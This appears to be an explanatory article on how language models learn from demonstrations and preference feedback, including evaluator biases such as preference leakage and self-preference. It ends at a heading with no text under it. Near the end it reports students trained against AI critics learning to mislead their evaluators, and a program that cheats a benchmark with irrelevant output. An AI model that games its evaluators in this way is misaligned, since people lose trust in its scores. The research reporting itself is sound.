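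Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same result under idealised conditions. Suppose the reward model can represent only rewards of the form $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\pi$ is a model that the student could become. Fitting the reward to the preferences then selects one such model, $\hat\pi$. In the simplest version of the theorem, the reinforcement learning stage maximises reward plus entropy, and its solution is

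$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\log\hat\pi(y'\mid x)\big)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

because the probabilities in the denominator sum to one. Reinforcement learning arrives at the model that direct training on the pairs would have found. A similar theorem covers DPO and the KL penalty. The proofs assume perfect optimisation and a reward model exactly as expressive as the student, and the DPO version also assumes that the student can represent the best policy. They hold for any amount of preference data.

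The team then tested this on real models, using human preferences to train the open Pythia series to summarise Reddit posts. For "offline" training, they ran DPO on the original preference pairs. For "online" training, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint as the student. The student wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the team trained the student with DPO on the best and worst. Both methods used DPO with the same settings, so only the training data differed.

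Summaries from online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than those from offline training, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed roughly constant as the team varied the amount of preference data. Online training even improved a student that had already finished offline DPO on the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation for the online lead | Test | Result |
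|---|---|---|
| Online training exploits quirks of the GPT-4o judge | Measure the training objective directly, without GPT-4o | Online training still improved the offline-trained student |
| Online training stays closer to the starting model | Use the same penalty for both methods | The lead remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the data for online training by adding prompts | The win rate barely rose |
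| Reward models make better use of varied data | Draw every training summary from the SFT model | Online training still improved the offline-trained student |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | Use each type of reward model to pick the best of many summaries | Separate reward models did pick better, but they were also more accurate on familiar answers |

A separate reward model predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than the reward implied by a DPO-trained student, although both had learned from the same data. This suggests that judging responses was easier to learn than generating them.

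Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer takes a simpler rule than writing a good one. For example, you can check a route through a maze by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk through the maze you need to know which way to turn at every junction. DPO has to learn the equivalent of the turns directly from the preference data. A reward model learns the simpler check, and reinforcement learning then works out the turns by computation. In effect, this narrows the search to students that are optimal for some simple reward.

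Two experiments made writing a summary about as easy as judging one. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training improved the offline-trained student by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a person's reference summary. Judging by this standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it out. Online training did not improve the student, although a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the student had not reached its limit.

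The results of these experiments matched the hypothesis's predictions, but the experiments changed more than the size of the gap, so the results could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little to improve, and a reward model that predicts ROUGE-L badly wouldn't help, whatever the reason for its errors. The hypothesis also gets some support from a comparison of model sizes, in which reward models much smaller than the student picked summaries about as well as those of the same size. Swamy and colleagues describe theirs as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which seems fair.

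The study compares two ways of using the same preferences, and no stronger model wrote demonstrations for the student, so it doesn't show that training on preferences beats copying a strong teacher's answers. But it gives a reason to think the offline DPO in most of Sharma and colleagues' experiments got less out of GPT-4's preferences than it could have.

This mechanism fails where judging is as hard as writing. To check the date of a battle in an essay, a critic has to know the date, and a critic that knows the date could have written it correctly. Unlike people, language models may also be no better at judging answers than at writing them. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models are often better at generating answers than at tasks such as picking the better of two.

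### Rewards recovered from the demonstrations

A reinforcement learning stage can improve a student even when nobody supplies any preferences. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, trained four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations from a public dataset. They saved a checkpoint halfway through SFT and another at the end, and then gave each token $a$, following the text $s$, the reward

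$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s)$$

This reward is high for tokens that the second half of SFT made more probable. The student then wrote its own answers to the same prompts and trained to increase the total reward. All the information came from the demonstrations that SFT had already used.

Li and colleagues justify the reward with a proof that SFT is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They illustrate the reward with an arithmetic problem about overtime pay. When they changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2, the reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens.

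The resulting models beat their SFT checkpoints on all three sets of prompts, with win rates between 55% and 67% as judged by GPT-4o. Their MT-Bench scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 10. Without the halfway checkpoint, win rates fell to between 40% and 51%. The reward is then just the log-probability of the answer, which is never positive, so the student can raise its total reward by writing less.

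This makes it harder to measure what a critic adds. Suppose a developer follows SFT with reinforcement learning on GPT-4's preferences, and the resulting model wins 60% of comparisons with the SFT checkpoint. Some of that gain might have appeared without a critic, because SFT had not made full use of the demonstrations. Repeating the reinforcement learning with a reward taken from the demonstrations would help show how much of the gain came from the critic.

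On the one set of prompts where the team varied the temperature, the trained model beat the SFT model at every setting, so the gains do not seem to come only from a sharper distribution. Length is harder to rule out as an explanation because the team did not adjust the win rates for it. The team also compared the trained model with the SFT model, which imitates the teacher, rather than with the teacher's own answers. The method therefore improved on SFT but may not have surpassed the demonstrations.

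### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Li and colleagues derive their reward by comparing a better version of a model with a worse one. Geng and colleagues apply a similar comparison to whole answers. Their delta learning hypothesis holds that a student can improve by learning to prefer one answer to another, even when the student could write a better answer than either. That would explain why SFT on weaker models' answers made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worse, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, improved it. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct followed the same pattern. Its benchmark average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

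Researchers isolated this effect in a deliberately artificial experiment. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averages 5.9 bold headings per answer. They trained it on answers with fewer headings than that, treating the answers with more headings as better.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
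| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to a different answer with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the student towards the three headings in its training examples. DPO trained it to use more headings, and it went far beyond any example, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with no difference had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the direction of the preference.

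The experiment also exposes a weakness of learning from pairs of answers. A pair shows the student what to change but not how far to take the change, and an answer with 81 headings would be unreadable. If the difference between two answers is only a rough guide to quality, a student that follows it too far will get worse.

#### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The correct rule is a direction $\theta^*$ in a space with many dimensions, and a model is more accurate the more closely its own direction matches. One teacher, $\theta_c$, labels the preferred examples, and a worse teacher, $\theta_r$, labels the rejected ones. The average training update then points along

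$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The better teacher matches the correct rule more closely, so this difference always has a positive component along $\theta^*$, however inaccurate both teachers are. The difference also contains some of the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions, the errors of randomly chosen teachers are almost unrelated to the student's, so they rarely make its mistakes worse. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

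Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors are probably correlated. If the better model in a pair also has more of some bias that the student shares, training will strengthen that bias. The proof also requires training to stop before the student starts to learn the teachers' errors.

#### What the Tülu 3 result depends on

In the Tülu 3 experiment, training on preference pairs from two small Qwen models raised the SFT checkpoint's average score from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. GPT-4o gave the preferred answers in the Qwen pairs an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data. The same recipe raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data.

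Geng and colleagues note, however, that the Tülu checkpoint had already been trained on stronger demonstrations, including answers written by people or GPT-4o. The preference stage may have brought out abilities the model had learned from those demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that a student can do without a strong critic after learning from strong teachers, which fits Sharma and colleagues' view of where the quality comes from. It doesn't show that weak models could replace strong ones throughout the pipeline.

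Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned the Tülu checkpoint on answers from each of several Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model gained more than SFT on the 72B model's answers. This comparison would otherwise be close to a matched demonstration baseline, but the same caveat applies. The checkpoint had already had a full round of SFT on strong answers, which may have left less for another round to add. For each source of preferred answers, the team also reported DPO's best result across different sources of rejected answers.

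#### When a difference does not help

To find out which pairs are useful, the team made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's answers. Results improved as the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the two models' answers widened to about 0.55 points out of 5, then levelled off. Preferred answers from the 1.5B model helped less than expected from the gap alone, probably because that model was much weaker than the student. They still raised the student's average by 2.1 points.

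Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model, while the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, the student became less likely to write either answer in a pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was harmful because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so DPO was teaching it to avoid good writing. If so, training on pairs of excellent answers can be worse than training on pairs of mediocre ones.

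A model can also be better on average but worse in some respect. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work better on Qwen 2.5 3B than on the 1.5B model. After the Tülu student learned to prefer the 3B model's answers, its average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data instead lowered the score to 79.1, so the prompts that the two datasets share may account for much of the drop. Still, ranking answers by model size trains the student on all the differences between the models, including the unwanted ones.

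Olmo 3's preference pairs also rank answers by model size, but the preferred answers came from a model much stronger than the 7B student. The pairs are therefore evidence that a model can learn from contrasts, but not that it can learn from weak answers.

### Critics no stronger than the student

Ranking answers by model size requires no critic. Other experiments use a weak critic and show that it can help even if it is often wrong. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 matched people's confident choices between two summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. People preferred summaries from a student trained with the small critic to those from the SFT model in 68% of comparisons. The figure for a student trained with the large critic was 71%, but the difference between the two students' results was not statistically significant.

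Averaging over many pairs can explain how such an unreliable critic produces such a good student. If a critic picks the better of two answers with probability $q$, and its errors are random, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a score difference of

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The difference in reward is about 0.52 for a critic that is right 62.7% of the time and 1.27 for one that is right 78.0%. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the weaker critic's scores are closer together, which a smaller $\beta$ can make up for. Estimating the smaller difference reliably takes more pairs, but labels from a small model are cheap.

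In summarisation, the demonstrations were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and people preferred the summaries from the student trained with the large critic 79% of the time. Imitating the demonstrations may account for some of that lead, since an SFT model can also improve on noisy human writing, but the student's 71% win rate over the SFT model shows that feedback contributed. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which people may favour, but they still beat the SFT model after Lee and colleagues adjusted for length.

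The summarisation experiment with the small critic did not quite show a model improving itself, because the critic had been through general instruction tuning while the student had trained only on Reddit summaries. That tuning may have given the critic useful information that the student lacked. A second experiment, on helpful dialogue, removed this difference by using the same PaLM 2 checkpoint as both the starting student and the critic. The critic rated each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and people preferred the trained model to its starting checkpoint 66% of the time.

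This result is the clearest evidence that feedback can add something other than a stronger model's quality. The pipeline had no stronger model to copy, so the matched demonstration baseline would be SFT on the student's own answers. A simpler explanation is that training may have just made the model more consistent, which a lower temperature might also have done.

The gains from feedback also don't generalise to every dataset. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither human nor AI feedback improved much on supervised fine-tuning after Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

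#### A very small critic trained on human preferences

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, went further and used a critic with only 125 million parameters. They split about 100,000 human-labelled comparisons of chatbot answers in half, trained the critic, OPT-125M, on one half, and had it relabel the other. They then used DPO to train students with up to 13 billion parameters on either the critic's labels or the original human ones.

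A separate large reward model scored the students' answers. The critic's labels led to slightly higher scores for every student, with 4.84 against 4.63 for a 1.3B student and 6.91 against 6.69 for a 13B student. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student, neither had a clear advantage. The critic's size made little difference. The 1.3B student scored 4.78 with a 1.3B critic and 4.91 with an 8B critic. It scored 4.52 with GPT-4 working only from a prompt.

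The small critic was a weak writer, but unlike GPT-4, it had learned from tens of thousands of human judgements on exactly this kind of comparison. The students were therefore still learning from people, through the critic. The experiment is good evidence for the generation-verification gap, because a model far too small to write good answers learned to judge them usefully. It is weaker evidence that a critic can help without having better information than the student. The approach could still save a lot of labelling. When people labelled only a sixteenth of the comparisons, using the critic's labels for the rest worked almost as well as using human labels (4.31 against 4.37).

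Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where the critic had contradicted the human label. It scored 4.01, which was 1.79 points above the untrained model. This is weak evidence that wrong labels work almost as well as right ones, because every student first went through SFT on the answers that the critic had chosen, and copying them probably produced some of the gain. The human labels were also unreliable. The large reward model scored the critic's choice higher in 44.3% of these disagreements.

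#### Where a weak critic fails

Averaging removes only random errors. If a critic consistently prefers long answers, or whichever answer it reads first, the reward model learns that preference as though it were quality. Lee and colleagues found that smaller critics were more affected by the order of the answers, so they showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI feedback as a substitute for human judgement and identifies how the substitute's bias affects later training as a key question. One approach it describes combines plentiful AI labels with a small number of careful human ones.

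The accuracy of a critic's labels may matter more than the results with small critics suggest. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues trained two students using critics whose labels matched human choices at different rates. The student with the more accurate labels won significantly more often, but Lee and colleagues do not treat a comparison of only two students as conclusive.

Close comparisons are also a problem for a weak critic. When Tao and Li's small critic agreed with people, the preferred answer scored an average of 2.27 points higher than the rejected one on the large reward model. When they disagreed, the critic's choice scored an average of 0.36 points lower, so most of its mistakes were probably between answers of similar quality. These pairs were hard for GPT-4 too. Asked about each pair ten times, it gave its more common verdict 66% of the time on average, compared with 84%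 when the critic and people agreed. As a student model improves, its answers may become more alike in quality, which would give a weak critic more of the comparisons it tends to get wrong.

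## Evaluators that favour the teacher's students

Many of the results so far rely on scores from a language model that often also wrote the student's training data or supplied its feedback. A student that has learned to write like that model may score well even if its answers are no better. This can exaggerate the benefit of feedback, but it can also inflate the imitation baseline's score.

### Early imitation models that copied ChatGPT's style

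Human raters can also mistake style for quality, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from ShareGPT, and the rest from a research dataset and public Discord servers. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

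The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, the imitation models did no better than the base model, and adding more ChatGPT answers didn't help. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, LLaMA 13B fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best model gave an overview, a numbered list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

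Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. Later distillation results suggest this was too pessimistic, because imitation can transfer skills when the data targets them and the student is strong enough. Even in the original study, about 6,000 ChatGPT examples in the style of Natural Questions raised LLaMA 13B's score from 20% to 27%. The later gains from on-policy distillation on ALFWorld are stronger evidence, because the simulated environment determines success and a confident tone doesn't affect the score. The finding about ratings still stands, since neither the crowd workers nor GPT-4 could reliably distinguish a skilled student from a fluent one.

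### How preference leakage works

AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* cautions that GPT-4 and Claude may favour longer answers and models fine-tuned on their outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the second effect in *Preference Leakage*. They define preference leakage as score inflation caused by the evaluator being related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The two may be the same model or belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT, or one may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs.

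In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each set of answers. They used the base versions because the instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from one of the teachers. The three teachers then compared the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

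Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of teacher $i$'s student when teacher $j$ is the evaluator. For teachers 1 and 2, the preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11}-A_1}{A_1}+\frac{W_{22}-A_2}{A_2}\right),\qquad A_1=\frac{W_{11}+W_{12}}{2},\quad A_2=\frac{W_{22}+W_{21}}{2}$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini produced these win rates:

| Evaluator | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
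|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% across the two evaluators. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the student's figure is 9.15 points higher, or 19.9% of the average. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and its figure with Gemini as the evaluator is also 9.15 points higher, or 16.9% of the average. The score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%.

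If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to $d/\big(4A_1(1-A_1)\big)$, where $d$ is the gap between the win rates that the two evaluators give the same student. For evenly matched students, the score equals $d$, so a score of 18.4% means that swapping the evaluator moved the win rate by about 18 points. Here, that was enough to change the winner.

The table gives the average score over both benchmarks for each pair of teachers.

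| Teachers, also serving as evaluators | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The formula compares two evaluators only with each other, so the near-zero scores in the last row don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are impartial. If both evaluators liked the same style and both students had learned it, the score would be zero even if both evaluators overrated both students. A high score also doesn't show which evaluator is more biased. When three people compared answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, their verdicts suggested that Gemini favoured its student most and Llama 3.3 least.

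### What increases the leakage

Leakage grows as the teacher and evaluator become more closely related. Li and colleagues varied that relationship for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between teacher and evaluator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had trained on the evaluator's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
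| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The score also depends on whether students imitate the teachers' answers or learn from their preferences. SFT on the teachers' answers produced the score of 23.6%, but DPO on their preferences produced only 5.2%. The DPO students had first gone through SFT on human-written answers, so GPT-4o and Gemini influenced them only by choosing between pairs of answers. Students seem to pick up a teacher's style much more from its text than from its preferences. Putting the evaluator's answers into the preference pairs, as Direct Nash Optimization does with GPT-4 Turbo's, probably produces a score above 5.2%.

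Diluting the teacher's answers with human-written text or other models' answers lowered the score, but the team found no safe threshold. They also report that smaller students show more leakage, although the trend is uneven. In Llama 3, the score falls from 26.8% for the 1B version to 23.4% for the 8B version, but among the Qwen 2.5 students, the 3B model scores highest at 35.4%, compared with 31.1% for the 0.5B model.

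When asked to identify their students' answers, the evaluators did about as well as guessing, or worse. But a small classifier trained for the purpose identified a student's teacher 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. These drops suggest that much of the leakage comes from style and formatting, though the rewriting may also have removed real differences in clarity. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming.

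Public leaderboards provide less evidence. Three Vicuna models, which had learned from ChatGPT's answers, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than in human votes, but three models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Self-preference

Leakage resembles self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than their quality deserves. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. To separate bias from quality, the team compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

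All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Win rates would have been misleading, because Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons but still ranked its answers 0.73 places higher than the other models did.

Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer 99.4% of the time, but the other seven models also ranked its answers highly, at about 2.0 on average. Because no answer can rank above first, the model's measured bias of 0.97 places was almost the largest possible. This limit makes the rank measure less informative for the best models. The other seven models are also not a neutral standard, and the physicians' review that could provide one was still incomplete.

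Evaluators also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models evaluate one another's answers, with no model evaluating its own. A family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the evaluator in that family than from the other three evaluators. With answer quality held fixed, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points. Comparing an evaluator's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

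Familiarity may be part of the explanation. On average, the evaluators gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, but familiarity would also help explain preference leakage, because SFT trains a student to write text that is probable under the teacher.

Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly models preferred their own answers when those answers were wrong or inferior, then replaced each one with another model's answer that had also lost to the alternative. This control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some bias remained, particularly in several larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice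 test of knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62.0% probability of being better, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

A student's score can be inflated even if the evaluator does not favour its own text. If the teacher gets a fact wrong and the student copies the mistake, the teacher may well accept that mistake when it is also used as the evaluator.

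### Length and the length-controlled win rate

Evaluators also tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compared GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers with those it gave under different instructions. Asking it to be concise cut its win rate from 50% to 22.9%, while asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

They corrected for this by fitting a statistical model to the evaluator's verdicts:

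$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the overall difference between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second term depends on $\Delta_x$, the difference in length between their answers to prompt $x$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The $\tanh$ limits the effect of large differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. Setting $\Delta_x$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

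With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF. One Mistral model trained with DPO, which submitted the best of 16 answers to each prompt, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. After the correction, both were at about 30%. Part of the gain in raw win rate after feedback training can therefore come just from longer answers.

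The correction does not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length, which matters when two training methods differ by only a few points. The correction also does not adjust for other features that evaluators may like, such as lists and a confident tone.

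### Scores above GPT-4

Human voters rated Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, almost exactly level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports Elo ratings of 1187 for Gemma and 1186 for GPT-4. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 51.1%, while GPT-4's was 35.3%.

Further training widened the gap. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a simpler variant of DPO, raised the Gemma model's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo to 72.4%. On Chatbot Arena, the model rose from 36th place to 25th. The same win rate among people would have put it about 168 Elo points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo and near the top. People preferred the trained model to the original, but by much less than AlpacaEval implied. Its scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge changed by less than a point.

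Deliberate cheating can raise win rates even further. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a program that returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt.

A win rate above 50% against the teacher therefore shows only that one evaluator preferred the student's answers more often than not, possibly because of their length or layout rather than their quality. When the teacher is also the evaluator, its preference for its own answers should work against the student, which makes a win more impressive. But a student trained on the teacher's preferences may have learned enough about what the teacher rewards to overcome this bias.

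### Which side benefits when one model fills every role

When GPT-4 is the teacher, critic and evaluator, its biases can affect the scores in two ways. Students that copy GPT-4's answers learn its style, while students trained on its preferences learn what it rewards. Which group gains more depends on the comparison.

| Baseline | Feedback pipeline | Likely effect of using GPT-4 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
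| SFT on a weak teacher's answers | The same SFT, then GPT-4's feedback | Exaggerates the gain from feedback |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | SFT on a weak teacher's answers, then GPT-4's feedback | Could favour either side, but probably imitation if the feedback training is short and uses a fixed dataset |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | The same SFT, then GPT-4's feedback | Exaggerates the gain from feedback |

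The second row is the main comparison by Sharma and colleagues. They used the same model as critic and evaluator, which was meant to favour feedback, but the leakage results suggest that it also favoured imitation, perhaps more. This bias could plausibly explain imitation's lead of five or six points for Mistral 7B, since changing the evaluator can move a win rate by 18 points. Their result with GPT-4 as both teacher and critic is more convincing, because feedback added nothing even though the bias should have made it look useful.

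Longer training against a critic shifts the comparison in favour of feedback. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a reference evaluator and trained smaller Qwen3 critics to imitate its scores. They then used GRPO to train students to get high scores from the small critics. When the critics gave scores without reasoning first, their scores for the students kept rising while the reference evaluator's eventually fell.

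Students trained with critics that reasoned before scoring also did very well with the reference evaluator. But Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the students had learned to mislead it. The students also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as evaluator, one 8B student won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use an evaluator from a different family than the teacher and critic. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* describes a 2026 experiment that used one model to supervise the training of a ranking system and an unrelated one to test it. Under the independent evaluator, a student scored 0.771 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, while its teacher scored 0.577. The paper attributes the gap to quirks of the training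 judge that the teacher had learned but did not pass on to the student. Models from different families may still share biases, because their training data probably includes much of the same web text.

Using several evaluators reduces reliance on any one of them, but the results still depend on which evaluators are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. When they showed each pair of answers in both orders, the evaluators changed their verdict 55.4% of the time, so testing a single order is not enough.

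A developer can check whether the choice of evaluator matters by scoring both models twice, once with the teacher and once with an unrelated model. Suppose the imitation baseline leads by 66 to 64 when the teacher is the evaluator, but trails by 60 to 62 when the unrelated model is. The ranking then depends on the evaluator, and the scores don't show which evaluator is right, so the developer can't rely on the teacher's scores alone to decide which model is better.

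Attempts to reduce evaluator bias have had mixed results. Ansari and colleagues found that hiding the models' names did not remove self-preference, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Adding scoring criteria barely reduced the bias, from 1.26 places to 1.22.

Li and colleagues tested five remedies on comparisons that people had already judged. Each comparison included an answer from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model minus the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other model.

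| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the evaluator about bias | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
| Applying one correction to every verdict | 20.7 |
| Applying a correction estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy, contextual calibration, made a large difference, and it requires a held-out set of similar comparisons. The small benefit from reasoning may not be reliable, since Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. The failure of paraphrasing is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which removing style roughly halved the leakage score. But that score measures disagreement between two evaluators, and rewriting may make them agree more without bringing either closer to human judgement.

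Human experts avoid the problem of an evaluator related to the teacher, and Gudibande and colleagues recommend using them with prompts difficult enough to expose real differences. But expert judgements are slow to collect and noisy when answers are close in quality. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two graduate-level researchers agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

A cheaper option is to have people check a sample of the evaluator's scores. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* describes a 2026 experiment in which language models supplied both the rewards and the evaluation. Its three authors rated 150 responses without seeing the evaluator's scores. The evaluator agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). They took this as support for using the evaluator to track changes during training,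 but not to measure absolute levels. To compare imitation with feedback, a developer would also need to check that the evaluator's errors don't favour one method, because high overall agreement can hide a bias of a few points.

Factual tests catch a different problem. They exposed a weakness in the ChatGPT imitators that both crowd workers and GPT-4 had missed. Style matters much less when a program can score the answers. For open-ended prompts, an expert can check the factual claims separately before giving an overall rating, so a confident tone is less likely to hide a mistake.

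## Teacher answers already present in the base model

Some developers skip demonstrations and apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Much of the gain may still come from stronger models, because the pretraining data may already include many of their answers. Reinforcement learning may then mostly teach the model to use what it learned from those answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known run of this kind. Its developers thought demonstrations might limit the model, partly because human-written solutions often leave out steps for reflecting on an answer or checking it. They instead rewarded correct answers and let the model find its own way of reasoning. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the base model's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add any intentionally.

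### How teacher text gets in

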